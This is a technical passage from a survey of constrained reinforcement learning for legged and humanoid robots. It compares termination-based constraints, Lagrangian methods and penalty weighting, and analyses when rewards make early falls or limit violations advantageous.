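Neither the simulation nor the hardware tests include a policy trained with well-tuned penalties, so they don't show whether terminations keep torque lower than such penalties would, or how much tuning time terminations save.

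The tables also report violations of only the torque limit. Chane-Sane and colleagues plot joint torques and speeds for one climb onto a 24 cm platform, during which the torque stayed within 3 Nm. They give no violation rates for foot forces, collisions or joint accelerations.

The results don't report early falls either. The success rates don't separate falls from attempts where the robot stopped, and there are no episode lengths from training. The tracking reward was never negative, so a fall couldn't have raised the return. Testing whether moving penalties into terminations prevents deliberate falls would require also training the same robot with a mostly negative reward and recording how soon each version fell.

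### Parkour from camera images

*SoloParkour* used CaT on Solo-12 for harder movements. Its reward was the robot's speed in the commanded direction, up to a cap, with the survival bonus and clipping described in the previous section. The constraints again covered collisions, foot forces, torque, joint motion and body tilt. New constraints limited joint positions and how far the robot could turn away from its commanded direction. Another new constraint discouraged stumbling, which Chane-Sane and colleagues defined as a horizontal force on a foot more than four times the vertical force.

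Reusing old data in the second stage of training required a change to CaT. The maximum termination probabilities and the estimates of the worst violation change during training, so a stored δ would soon be out of date. Chane-Sane and colleagues therefore stored the sizes of the violations and recalculated δ whenever they used the data. Milosevic and colleagues later developed stochastic decision horizons, another form of termination that works with stored data.

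Two separately trained policies each attempted every obstacle ten times on the real robot. They climbed a step in 85% of attempts, leapt a gap in 70% and crawled under a barrier in 100%. The robot climbed a 40 cm step, one and a half times its standing height, and leapt a 35 cm gap.

Most of the comparisons concern vision. Policies that only imitated the first-stage policy did worse on nearly every obstacle, especially the gaps. Policies trained without constraints in the second stage got further across the simulated terrain, but they violated their limits far more often, and Chane-Sane and colleagues considered them unsuitable for the real robot. With CaT, the torque violations they plotted for individual joints stayed below 4% and body-tilt violations below 10% on most levels. These rates cover only successful crossings, so they exclude times when a robot was falling or stuck.

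This comparison shows that the constraints restrain the robot and make it less agile. But the unconstrained version had nothing in their place, so the comparison doesn't show what penalties would have done. Chane-Sane and colleagues write that constraints were easier to tune than penalties and were crucial for transfer to the real robot, but they report no experiment comparing the two.

In the hardware tests, the policy respected the motor limits but probably drew more current than the batteries could safely supply, because neither the simulator nor the constraints included the battery. A general penalty on torque or power would at least have discouraged high currents, whereas a torque constraint has no effect below its limit.

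### Pushing objects with a mobile arm

In *Dynamic object goal pushing with mobile manipulators through model-free constrained reinforcement learning*, Dadiotis, Mittal and colleagues (2025) used CaT with PPO to train a policy for an ANYmal carrying a six-joint arm. The robot had to push an unfamiliar object to within 10 cm and 10° of a target pose. The policy didn't have to learn to walk, because a separate, already trained controller moved the legs. The policy told this controller how to move the body and directly commanded five of the arm's joints.

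Four terms stayed in the reward. The largest, with a weight of 2.5, rewarded moving the object towards its target pose. The others rewarded reaching for the object (1.25, later cut to a quarter), moving it in the right direction (0.156) and smooth commands (0.3). For smoothness, which is usually a penalty, Dadiotis and colleagues used a positive exponential that shrinks as the commands change faster, as in standard tracking rewards. The total reward therefore couldn't become negative, and the policy didn't need a separate survival bonus.

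The constraints had 62 components in nine groups. Dadiotis and colleagues gave these groups a wide range of maximum termination probabilities. Most of these maximums rose over the first 12,000 of 20,000 updates. They then measured how often 4,096 simulated robots violated each constraint.

| Constraint | Final $p^{\max}$ | Time in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted collisions | 1 | 0.010% |
| Arm joint positions | 0.9 | 0.011% |
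| Arm joint speeds | 0.9 | 0.007% |
| Range of arm commands | 0.9 | 0.014% |
| Tilt of the object (10°) | 0.25 | 0.298% |
| Range of body commands | 0.2 | 0.059% |
| Rate of change of arm commands | 0.05 | 0.032% |
| Arm joint torques | 0.015 | 0.189% |
| Leg joint torques | 0.01 | 0.473% |

The constraints with a $p^{\max}$ of at least 0.9 had the fewest violations, and the two torque limits were among the three with the most. At γ = 0.99, a robot with the worst leg torque violation at every step would still keep about half its return, while one with the worst arm position violation at every step would keep about 0.1%. Dadiotis and colleagues chose low values for the arm's torque limits because these were nominal ratings that the motors can briefly exceed. They attribute the leg violations mainly to the existing walking controller, which had been trained without forces on the arm.

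These probabilities serve partly as penalty weights, since they set how strictly the robot observes each limit. Dadiotis and colleagues tuned the reward and constraint terms by hand until training converged in simulation. They ended up with seven different final values, whereas Chane-Sane and colleagues had used two groups to avoid a list of weights.

A further experiment shows that a constraint can block learning. When the reaching reward led the arm to randomly chosen points on the object's sides, limiting the object's tilt reduced the share of objects that toppled from 6.93% to 3.46% and raised success slightly, from 90.00% to 91.35%. When the reward led the arm to the object's centre instead, the tilt limit reduced success from 88.70% to 49.80%. The robot tipped the object so often early in training that terminations kept it from discovering the reward for moving the object. The tilt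 limit's $p^{\max}$ was fixed at 0.25 from the start of training.

On the real robot, the policy succeeded in 80% to 93% of attempts with seven objects weighing 2.5 to 13.3 kg. In most failures, it pushed the object close to the target and then stopped. Dadiotis and colleagues didn't compare CaT with penalties or with another constrained method.

*Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors* (2025), both on walking robots that handle objects, present the same termination formula.

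### A biped with point feet

Falling is a much greater risk for Bolt, a small two-legged robot with six motors, no arms, and feet that each touch the ground at a single point. Unlike a quadruped, it can't stand still. Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues (2025) trained it with CaT and PPO in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion*.

Only two reward terms remained, both positive exponentials, for following the commanded speed and turning rate. The safety constraints covered collisions, turning upside down, foot forces, and joint torque, speed and acceleration. Other constraints limited the angles of the body, hips and knees. Two gait constraints required exactly one foot to be on the ground and each foot to stay in the air for a minimum time.

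The real robot walked forwards at up to $0.54\sqrt{gL}$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration and $L$ is leg length. Humans typically walk at around $0.5\sqrt{gL}$. The robot recovered after the experimenters pulled a carpet from under it, and they measured its balance with more than 300 pushes. It followed speed commands poorly, drifting more at higher speeds, and Roux and colleagues attribute this partly to its lack of a direct speed measurement.

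Bolt made more than 50 jumps in a row after a new policy was trained with a different gait constraint, which allowed either no feet or both feet on the ground. Changing the constraint is a simple way to specify a different gait. Standing on both feet would also satisfy the new contact rule, however, so the air-time constraint probably made the robot leave the ground.

Bolt learned to stay upright with a positive reward and no hand-set penalties, which fits the earlier analysis of when falling increases total reward. But Roux and colleagues did not train a policy with penalties for comparison or report episode lengths. They also found that the real robot collapsed immediately unless training included accurate joint friction, and that motor delays were also critical, so the constraints alone can't explain the successful transfer.

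The evidence that the robot respected its limits is weak. The paper treats an average ground force of 90% of body weight as confirmation that the foot-force limit held in practice, but individual impacts can exceed the limit even when the average is low. The paper doesn't report peak forces or violation rates.

### Limits without gait rules

*LoComposition* (Kordos, Franz and colleagues, 2026) used constraints only for hardware limits, although they can also encode a designer's gait preferences. The Unitree Go2 was trained with CaT on rough ground, with soft limits on joint torque (20 Nm), speed, acceleration, action rate and body tilt, all with a final $p^{\max}$ of 0.25. Contact with the body or thighs, very high foot forces and extreme thigh angles ended the episode and reset the robot.

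The reward was the usual speed-tracking terms minus a penalty on mechanical power. Kordos and colleagues trained 12 policies for each version in the table, except the one with penalties for exceeding limits, for which they trained three. Terrain level measures progress through increasingly difficult ground. Cost of transport is the energy used, divided by the robot's weight and the distance travelled. The last column gives the share of time in violation for the worst combination of joint and limit, so it isn't directly comparable with the rates for Solo-12.

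| Version | Terrain level | Cost of transport | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaT limits and power penalty | 3.11 | 0.28 | 0.50% |
| Same, with gait constraints | 2.65 | 0.43 | 0.9% |
| CaT limits only | 3.72 | 1.18 | 0.86% |
| CaT limits, gait constraints on flat ground only | 3.23 | 1.10 | 0.9% |
| CaT limits, gait constraints everywhere | 3.33 | 0.94 | 0.66% |
| Power penalty, no limits | 2.5 | 1.53 | 53.4% |
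| Penalties for exceeding limits, and power penalty | 3.01 | 0.34 | 1.9% |
| Conventional reward | 3.0 | 0.64 | 13.3% |

The gait constraints, on air time and the number of feet on the ground, made the robot worse at crossing terrain. The robot bounded instead of using the efficient trot that the power penalty produced without them. Chane-Sane and colleagues had avoided such conflicts on Solo-12 by switching style constraints off on rough ground, but this didn't help in Kordos and colleagues' version, and the policy kept the bounding gait it had learned on flat ground.

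Removing the limits increased violations the most, as the robot exploited inaccuracies in the simulator and exceeded at least one limit more than half the time. Kordos and colleagues also trained simulated versions of ANYmal C and Boston Dynamics' Spot, changing only the limits and the weight on power, which they scaled by mass. Both learned an efficient trot, with violations of 1.16% and 1.54% respectively.

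The power penalty can make the reward negative. Kordos and colleagues don't mention a survival bonus or clipping, but they raised the weight on power from zero to 0.008 over 12,000 updates, which keeps the penalty small until the robot can collect enough tracking reward to offset it. After 600 updates, an untrained robot using 400 W would lose 0.16 per step, instead of 3.2 at the full weight. The Go2 weighs about 15 kg, so the final policy's cost of transport corresponds to roughly 41 W at 1 m/s, or a loss of 0.33 per step at the full weight, compared with a maximum tracking reward of 1.5. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) argues that negative terms cause a different problem under CaT, because they can favour violating a constraint.

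Kordos and colleagues tested the policies with and without the power penalty on a real Go2, five times each per course. Both crossed flat ground every time. On a course with two platforms and a downward ramp, the policy with the penalty succeeded four times and the policy without it never did. The policy without the penalty had trained with the same terminations, but it exceeded its limits 14% of the time on this course, compared with 0.86% in simulation. A low violation rate in simulation therefore doesn't guarantee a low one on hardware. This policy's gait left all four feet off the ground about a quarter of the time, which made it sensitive to delays.

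### A first comparison with penalties

Kordos and colleagues report 56% better energy efficiency and 96% fewer violations than with a conventional reward based on the one by Rudin and colleagues. Both figures come from simulation, because Kordos's team didn't run the conventional policy on the real robot. The conventional reward penalizes torque and acceleration regardless of the limits used in the evaluation, and has no term for mechanical power. The two policies therefore differ in their training goals as well as in how those goals were enforced.

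The version with penalties for exceeding limits comes closer to the missing test. It kept the tracking reward and the power penalty but replaced CaT's terminations with a penalty for each limit,

$$p_i = \alpha\max(0, c_i),$$

where $c_i$ is the excess over limit $i$ and $\alpha$ is one weight shared by all limits. The resulting robot followed commands and crossed terrain almost as well as the one trained with CaT. Its violation rate was 1.9% instead of 0.50%, though, and it exceeded the torque limit about 15 times as often, by up to 37.8 Nm.

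This favours CaT, but Kordos and colleagues did little to tune the penalties. They tried three values of $\alpha$ (0.1, 10 and 50) with three seeds each, and only 10 produced a stable trot. As written, the formula also leaves each excess in its original units. At $\alpha = 10$, exceeding the torque limit by 1 Nm adds a penalty of 10, while exceeding the acceleration limit of 800 rad/s² by 5% adds 400. That may be why torque fared so badly. CaT avoids this imbalance by dividing each excess by its worst recent value. Some of its advantage could come from this normalization, which penalties could also use, rather than from the terminations.

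The experiment could also have tested whether robots learn to fall deliberately to avoid penalties. The tracking reward is at most 1.5 per step, so penalties this large would make an untrained robot's reward strongly negative. If a fall ended the episode and stopped the penalties, the robot would lose less reward by falling early. The robots trained with $\alpha = 10$ nevertheless learned to trot. Kordos and colleagues don't report what ended an episode in this version, how long the episodes lasted, or whether the failed runs at 0.1 and 50 ended in falls.

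## Other replacements for hand-set penalty weights (2024–2026)

The penalties that Kordos and colleagues tested may have done worse than CaT partly because they counted each excess over a limit in its original units. Other groups have addressed this weighting problem directly, some by letting training set the weight of each requirement and others by making a requirement count before the robot reaches the limit. They mainly wanted to reduce tuning, but their results are also relevant to falling, most clearly in a study of a small humanoid.

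### A task without a reward function

Kim, Oh and colleagues had kept three reward terms in 2023. Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) removed the reward altogether. In their method, Constraints as Rewards (CaR), the designer writes the task itself as a list of inequalities, and Lagrange multipliers determine how much each one counts. In the notation used earlier, the objective reduces to

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; -\sum_i \lambda_i\big(J_{C_i}(\pi)-\epsilon_i\big).$$

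The designer has to decide what counts as acceptable for each requirement, but not how much of one is worth giving up for another.

Ishihara and colleagues set out four general designs for constraint functions and used five constraints to teach Tachyon 3, a robot with six wheels on telescopic legs, to stand up. Their algorithm, QRSAC-Lagrangian, extends soft actor-critic, which reuses stored data and encourages varied actions. It uses quantile regression (the "QR" in the name), so the critic predicts a range of possible returns instead of only their average. The Adam optimizer adjusts the Lagrange multipliers that weight the constraints, which helps keep training stable as the changing weights alter what the critic has to predict.

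With CaR, the robot learned to stand up, and Ishihara and colleagues also tested it on hardware. CaT and PPO-Lagrangian both failed at the task. PPO-Lagrangian also adjusts its multipliers automatically, so automatic weighting alone can't explain CaR's success. The underlying learning algorithm probably mattered too.

A fall ends the episode and incurs a cost at the final step. Judging by the formulas, every earlier step contributes zero or less to the objective, so without this cost, falling would never lower the objective. The cost therefore acts as a termination penalty. If falling has its own multiplier, training can find a large enough penalty, because the multiplier keeps rising while the robot falls too often.

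The episode also ends when a hip joint moves faster than 2 rad/s. By the same reasoning, this termination must carry a cost, or the robot could avoid its remaining costs by swinging a hip.

### Weights that change during a flip

A multiplier gives a requirement the same weight throughout an episode. In a back-flip, however, the robot first has to crouch, then rotate as fast as it can, and then stop. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots*, a different team from Kim, Oh and colleagues, divided such movements into stages with separate rewards. For a back-flip by the Unitree Go1, a small quadruped, these were:

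| Stage | What the main rewards favour | What starts the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | Body still, level and 0.35 m high | A command to flip |
| Sit | Body still, level and 0.2 m high | Body height drops below 0.25 m |
| Jump | Height and backward rotation | All feet leave the ground |
| Air | Height and backward rotation | A foot touches the ground |
| Land | Body still, level and 0.35 m high | – |

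Every stage also rewards low torque and joint positions close to the default. Costs apply to body contact and to excessive joint position, speed and torque, each with the same budget of 0.025 that Kim, Oh and colleagues used. During the jump, another cost applies if the rear feet leave the ground before the front feet.

The algorithm, CoMOPPO, rescales every reward separately within each stage, so a squared torque doesn't swamp a height error in metres. It then combines the rewards using preference weights and updates the policy with the advantage

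$$A = \frac{A_R}{\sigma_R} - \eta \sum_{i\,:\,\text{over budget}} \frac{A_{C_i}}{\sigma_{C_i}}.$$

$A_R$ and $A_{C_i}$ are the advantages for the combined reward and for cost $i$, and each $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding advantage. A constraint is left out of the sum while the robot is within its budget. $\eta$ determines how strongly a violated constraint counts against the rewards.

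The real Go1 performed back-flips, rolled sideways and walked on its front legs. In simulation, the Go1 also flipped sideways, and the humanoid H1 performed back-flips and walked on its hands. Kim, Kwon and colleagues compared CoMOPPO with PPO and P3O on the Go1 back-flip, using five random seeds. They gave PPO fixed weights based on the average ratios during CoMOPPO's training and used the same weights for P3O's rewards. Only CoMOPPO completed the flip; the other two algorithms spent most of each episode in the Sit stage.

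The average weights from a successful run were therefore not enough, which supports rescaling during training. But the comparison included no separate search for good PPO weights and no test of the division into stages on its own.

The robots stuck in the Sit stage may be avoiding low rewards in another way. A robot that holds its body at 0.26 m has a height error of only 0.06 m and never enters the Jump stage, so it avoids the high torques of a jump and the risk of a bad landing. This explanation is inferred from the reward table. It resembles the early-termination incentive, except that the robot avoids low rewards by staying in a stage instead of by falling.

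All five rewards in the Stand, Sit and Land stages are at most zero before rescaling. If the rescaling only divides them by their spread, they remain at most zero. If it also subtracts their average, it acts like a reward offset that changes during training, and the rewards become positive on some steps. The paper doesn't describe what ends an episode, and its method relies on the body-contact cost to discourage falls. At least in the sideways roll, body contact with the ground can't end the episode, because the robot has to roll onto its back.

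### An energy budget for a small humanoid

Energy penalties are a likely cause of deliberate falls, since a robot on the ground needs no power to balance. *ECO* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned energy use into a constraint for BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg humanoid. Energy use was measured at each step as the absolute mechanical power of the leg motors. For walking at 0.1 m/s, the limit was 60 J over a 24-second episode, or 2.5 W on average. A second constraint required the robot to respond symmetrically to mirrored situations.

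The reward still had twelve terms with hand-set weights. Eight rewarded behaviors such as following commands and staying upright, and four penalized sliding feet, hard contacts, self-collisions and abrupt actions.

Huang and colleagues compared several ways to enforce the two constraints, with ten random seeds for each. They also trained ordinary PPO policies with an energy penalty at nine weights from 0.001 to 0.1.

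| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Settled at 60 J, with nearly full-length episodes |
| P3O | Met both budgets but took longer |
| IPO, energy weight 1 | Exceeded the energy budget |
| IPO, energy weight 10 | Met the energy budget, but episodes became shorter |
| CRPO | Met the budgets, but training was unstable |
| PPO, low energy penalty | Didn't reduce energy use |
| PPO, high energy penalty | Became unstable and fell often |

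Huang and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian, which had collapsed in some of Lee and colleagues' runs. Their energy budget of 60 J lets the multiplier fall again when the robot uses less than that, which Lee and colleagues' budget of zero did not allow. The robot still used about 60 J when they raised the multiplier's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 or 0.1.

On the real robot, the PPO-Lagrangian policy averaged 1.75 W, compared with 3.91 W for PPO and 9.12 W for a model predictive controller, which plans movements with a physical model of the robot. The averages cover ten 10-second runs at about 0.12 m/s. Huang and colleagues selected data with similar speeds from a larger set of experiments. Power varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.85 W even for the best policy. In the training simulator, the saving over PPO was smaller (2.20 W compared with 3.13 W).

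### Why the humanoid's episodes became shorter

Among these studies, the falls under high energy penalties are the clearest report of the problem described in the first section. The robot may have fallen because it saved too much energy and was too weak to balance, but the reward could also have favoured falling. With a command of 0.1 m/s, a robot standing upright and motionless earns about 3.9 per step from the terms for speed, turning, orientation, height and posture. At a penalty weight of 0.1 per watt, using 39 W cancels this reward. Ten joints, each applying a torque of 2 Nm at 2 rad/s, use 40 W.

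IPO's shorter episodes show that the problem can persist when energy use is constrained instead of penalised. Huang and colleagues attribute the shorter episodes to overly conservative behaviour. As with other cost budgets, the robot could also stay within the limit by falling early. At 10 W, a robot that fell after six seconds would use only 60 J.

Their choice of discount factors may have protected PPO-Lagrangian from this. They used 0.994 for reward and 0.90 for energy. If a robot receives reward $r$ and energy cost $c$ at every step, a fall gives up

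$$\frac{r}{1-0.994} \approx 167r$$

and avoids a weighted cost of

$$\frac{\lambda c}{1-0.90} = 10\lambda c.$$

Falling therefore increases the objective only if $\lambda c$ exceeds about $17r$, instead of $r$ as with a shared discount factor. In effect, the objective counts energy use over the next tenth of a second but reward over more than a second. This derivation ignores any rescaling during training, and Huang and colleagues don't discuss the effect. A designer could use a shorter horizon for costs as a simple safeguard, but the objective would then also leave out energy savings that take longer to appear.

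They used episode length to find the energy budget. An earlier PPO policy had reached nearly full-length episodes while using about 100 J, so they tried budgets of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 J. They chose 60 J, the lowest of these that still gave long episodes within 1,500 updates. Each search took around four hours. A search in joules is easier to interpret than one over penalty weights, but it started from a policy trained with penalties.

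When Huang and colleagues added limits on self-collision, foot speed during contact and foot clearance to their original two constraints, episodes became much shorter with PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and IPO. None of the three algorithms met the self-collision budget. Removing the self-collision and foot-speed constraints lengthened episodes, though they were still shorter than with the original two constraints alone.

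Huang and colleagues suggest that a humanoid's small area of support leaves fewer ways to satisfy many constraints at once. They also point out that a single critic has difficulty learning costs of different sizes, and that their critic's inputs made self-collisions hard to predict. The number of constraints can't be the only obstacle, because Kim, Oh and colleagues trained the two-legged Atlas with eleven constraints in simulation. Kim, Oh and colleagues rescaled their costs, one of the remedies Huang and colleagues propose.

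### Raising penalties as the robot approaches a limit

Lagrange multipliers react slowly, since they change only between updates and the robot has to exceed a budget before they rise. This is a serious drawback for a heavy robot that learns in the real world. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, kept penalties in the reward but recalculated their weights for every step of the gait. Their method, called ROGER, uses

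$$r = (1-\Delta)\,R_0 - \Delta\sum_i w_i R_i, \qquad \Delta = \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i x_i^2\Big), \qquad w_i = \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

$R_0$ is the task reward, $R_i$ is the size of penalty $i$, and $x_i$ is the estimated penalty divided by its limit. The estimate comes from recent episodes and includes a margin of three standard deviations for random exploration.

Suppose a robot walks at 0.3 m/s, its reward is its speed, and its only penalty is its sideways tilt, with a limit of 0.2 rad. When the estimated and actual tilt are both 0.1 rad, $\Delta$ is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75 × 0.3 − 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.20. When both are 0.2 rad, $\Delta$ is 1, so the speed no longer counts and the reward is −0.2. The method gives steps near a limit a negative reward by design.

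Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong first tested ROGER on a simulated Unitree B1, a 60 kg quadruped, with limits of 0.2 rad on roll and pitch. With ROGER, the robot walked at 0.6 m/s by the end of training and exceeded a limit once in 50,000 steps. A fixed penalty, chosen by grid search, led to three violations in 25,000 steps, and CRPO led to none, but both policies walked at about 0.3 m/s. They describe ROGER's speed gain as 50%, although the speeds they report imply a doubling. A method with Lagrange multipliers exceeded the limits on an estimated 2% of steps. The tuned fixed penalty was therefore nearly as safe as ROGER, but slower.

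A real B1 then learned to walk from scratch five times without falling. Each trial took about an hour, and the robot reached 0.3 m/s after roughly 40 minutes. This success was partly due to the controller, which generated a rhythmic gait, started with all its adjustable weights at zero, and varied its parameters only between episodes. An untrained PPO policy, by contrast, adds random noise at every step. The robot also dragged a support frame with slack ropes in case it fell.

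Tilt penalties discourage falling in a way that torque penalties don't, because the robot has to tilt to fall. The returns in this experiment covered only 20 steps. A fall that takes five steps at an average tilt of 0.8 rad incurs a total penalty of 4, the same as staying at the 0.2 rad limit for all 20 steps. So even if a fall ended the episode, the robot would gain little or nothing from it.

The incentive could be stronger in a second experiment, where PPO trained a simulated one-legged hopper with penalties on torque and tilt. In the standard version of this benchmark, the hopper receives an alive bonus at every step until a fall ends the episode. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong included this bonus in $R_0$, so ROGER reduces it near a limit and removes it once $\Delta$ reaches 1. The hopper then receives only penalties, which it could stop by falling.

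The hopper travelled 6.6 m, 20% further than with the benchmark's default reward, and used 57% less torque. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong say the method couldn't guarantee that the hopper wouldn't fall, because its dynamics are sensitive. Their four performance measures don't include episode length, so the results don't show whether the hopper ever fell to escape penalties.

The designer still chooses the limits and the safety margin. The formula as written also depends on units, so measuring tilt in degrees instead of radians would make each tilt penalty 57 times as large but leave $\Delta$ unchanged. The method's theoretical justification assumes that the best behaviour incurs no penalty, which holds for tilt penalties but not torque penalties.

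### Terminations that start before a violation

In *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026) made a similar change to CaT. They argue that CaT gives the policy a learning signal only after a violation, when a robot should already respond as it approaches the limit. Their method, DeCap, raises the termination probability from 70% of the limit onward. If $\hat c$ is the measured quantity divided by its limit, then

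$$\delta = \begin{cases} 0 & \hat c < 0.7,\\[2pt] p^{\max}\big[1-(1-u)^2\big] & 0.7 \le \hat c < 1,\\[2pt] p^{\max}+(1-p^{\max})\,\text{clip}\big(\tfrac{c}{\bar c},0,1\big) & \hat c \ge 1, \end{cases} \qquad u = \frac{\hat c-0.7}{0.3}.$$

Here $c$ is the excess over the limit and $\bar c$ is a running average of the worst excess. The largest $\delta$ across all constraints applies, as in CaT. But $p^{\max}$ is now the termination probability at the limit, and $\delta$ can rise to 1 above the limit. The exponent 2 in the middle line is adjustable, and Panchal and colleagues call it $\kappa$.

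For a leg joint with a torque limit of 20 Nm and $p^{\max} = 0.25$, $\delta$ is 0 up to 14 Nm, 0.19 at 17 Nm and 0.25 at 20 Nm. If the worst recent excess is 5 Nm, $\delta$ is 0.40 at 21 Nm. Unlike a logarithmic barrier, $\delta$ is always finite, and it rises fastest at the start of the margin and levels off towards the limit.

The criticism of CaT is correct for a single step, but over several steps CaT can also steer the policy away from violations before they occur. Its critic learns to predict less reward for permitted states that often lead to violations, which discourages actions that lead to those states.

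The margin also makes the limit stricter. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that stays at 17 Nm, well within its limit, keeps only about 5% of its return. Lowering the limit to 14 Nm in CaT might have much the same effect, but Panchal and colleagues didn't test this.

They trained policies for the Unitree G1 humanoid with separate limits for the upper body and for the legs and waist. The upper body has to stay steady to carry objects or a camera, while the legs need to react to the ground.

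| Constraint | Upper body | Legs and waist |
|---|---|---|
| Action rate | 5 rad/s | 20 rad/s |
| Joint acceleration | 20 rad/s² | 600 rad/s² |
| Joint torque | 4 Nm | 20 Nm |
| Joint speed | 1.5 rad/s | 10 rad/s |
| $p^{\max}$ | 0.50 | 0.25 |

They based these limits on measurements from an existing policy. For comparison, they trained one policy with penalties on abrupt actions and another with CaT, which used the leg limits for the whole body. In simulation, the results were:

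| Method | Action rate, upper / lower body (rad/s) | Time above action-rate limit, upper / lower body | Speed-tracking return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalties | 1.72 / 5.92 | 0.18% / 0.31% | 36.02 |
| CaT with leg limits everywhere | 1.63 / 6.70 | 1.43% / 0.25% | 34.17 |
| DeCap without the margin | 0.83 / 5.99 | – | – |
| DeCap | 0.65 / 5.02 | 0.12% / 0.13% | 35.00 |

Most of the upper-body improvement over CaT came before Panchal and colleagues added the margin. CaT's policy had upper-body limits on action rate and acceleration that were four to thirty times looser than theirs, so its higher violation rate there is weak evidence against terminations themselves. In the legs, where the limits were the same, the margin accounted for more than half of the improvement.

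In this comparison, the penalties led to fewer violations than CaT in three of the four categories that Panchal and colleagues measured, and to a slightly higher tracking return than DeCap. But penalties did clearly worse than CaT in the Go2 experiment, which suggests that their performance depends heavily on how carefully the designer chooses them.

On the real G1, DeCap reduced the upper body's action rate to 0.10 rad/s, from 0.25 rad/s with the penalties, but barely changed the legs' rate. The robot also walked on carpet, grass, gravel and slopes with a 1.2 kg weight on one hand. The operator had to step in to keep the robot stable with the comparison policies, but not with DeCap.

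The exponent and the starting margin are new settings that need careful tuning. Raising the exponent from 2 to 6 cut violations further but increased the speed error from 0.30 to 0.38 m/s. When the margin started at 50% of the limit instead of 70%, training collapsed, and the upper body exceeded its acceleration limit 3.5% of the time. The early terminations may have been too severe for an untrained robot, as when Chane-Sane and colleagues made every constraint hard.

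DeCap's reward has no smoothness penalties, but it keeps at least five other penalties, including one on body height with a weight of −10, so the total reward for a step can still be negative. If future rewards are likely to be negative, the robot could cut them off by moving close to a limit, without falling or violating any constraint. Panchal and colleagues don't describe a reward offset, what happens after a fall, or how long episodes lasted during training.

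## When a termination deters violations and when it rewards them (2026)

CaT deters violations by cutting off part of the robot's future reward, which works only if that reward is positive. DeCap's G1, Leziart and colleagues' H1 and Kordos and colleagues' Go2 all trained under terminations with some penalties still in the reward, so an untrained robot's total reward could be negative. In 2026, one research group worked out what adding a constant to the reward does under terminations, and another argued for rewriting every remaining penalty as a positive reward.

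### What a violation removes

Under CaT, a step with termination probability $\delta$ contributes

$$(1-\delta)\,(r+\gamma V'),$$

where $r$ is the reward at this step and $V'$ is the value of the next state. The second bracket is everything the robot can still expect to receive, including the current reward. If it is positive, a larger $\delta$ lowers the return. If it is negative, a larger $\delta$ removes part of a loss, so the return rises.

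Take the robot from the first section, which receives −0.05 at every step with $\gamma = 0.99$. Complying with every limit forever is worth −5. Breaking a soft constraint at every step, with $\delta = 0.25$, is worth

$$\frac{0.75\times(-0.05)}{1-0.99\times 0.75}\approx -0.15.$$

The early-termination incentive becomes an incentive to violate constraints, and it may be easier to act on than the original. Falling takes many steps, but a standing robot can exceed a torque limit in one step, and again in the next because CaT doesn't reset the simulator. CaT's normalization could make this worse. A violation gets the maximum $\delta$ only if it matches the worst recent one, so robots that gain from a high $\delta$ would commit larger violations from batch to batch.

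The sign of the bracket depends on later rewards as well as the reward at the current step. Suppose a hard landing gives a reward of −0.5, after which the robot receives 0.1 per step forever. The bracket is −0.5 + 9.9 = 9.4, so a violation during the landing still lowers the return. Now suppose the robot receives 1 at this step and −0.05 at every later one. The bracket is 1 − 4.95 = −3.95, so a violation raises the return even though the current reward is positive.

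Non-negative rewards are therefore sufficient but not necessary. A termination deters violations as long as continuing has positive value under the current policy. An untrained robot is the least likely to meet this condition. A designer can check it during training, since PPO's critic already estimates $V'$ for every recorded step.

A negative value also reverses the trade-off between violations and reward. When values are positive, a violation at $\delta = 0.25$ is advantageous only if it raises the remaining reward by more than a third, but when values are negative, it is advantageous even if it makes the remaining losses up to a third larger.

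### A reward offset as the price of a violation

The simplest remedy is a reward offset, a constant added to the reward at every step. Without terminations, an offset $b$ adds $b/(1-\gamma)$ to the return of every policy, so their ranking stays the same. With terminations, the robot collects the constant only while it survives, so the offset favours policies that survive longer. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) identified the constrained problem that such an offset solves.

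They begin by treating the discount factor as a random clock. At each step, the clock stops with probability $1-\gamma$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it stops after 99 steps on average. The expected reward at the stopping time $T$ equals the discounted return multiplied by $1-\gamma$. Separately, the robot survives each step with probability $1-\delta$. Let $B_T$ be 1 if it has survived every step up to and including $T$, and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

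$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[B_T\, r_T\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(B_T = 1)\ge\rho.$$

Reward counts only if the robot has survived, and its probability of surviving until the time limit must be at least $\rho$, which the designer chooses.

The proof writes the survival probability as a return. Given a sequence of states and actions, the chance of surviving to step $t$ is the product of the factors $1-\delta$ up to that step. A robot that earned exactly 1 at every step would therefore have an expected reward at the stopping time equal to its survival probability. With a Lagrange multiplier $\eta$ on the survival constraint, the objective and the constraint become sums over the same surviving steps, and they merge:

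$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(\prod_{k=0}^{t}(1-\delta_k)\Big)(r_t+\eta)\Big]-\eta\rho.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so for a fixed multiplier $\eta$, maximizing this expression means adding $\eta$ to the reward at every step as an offset and training with terminations as before.

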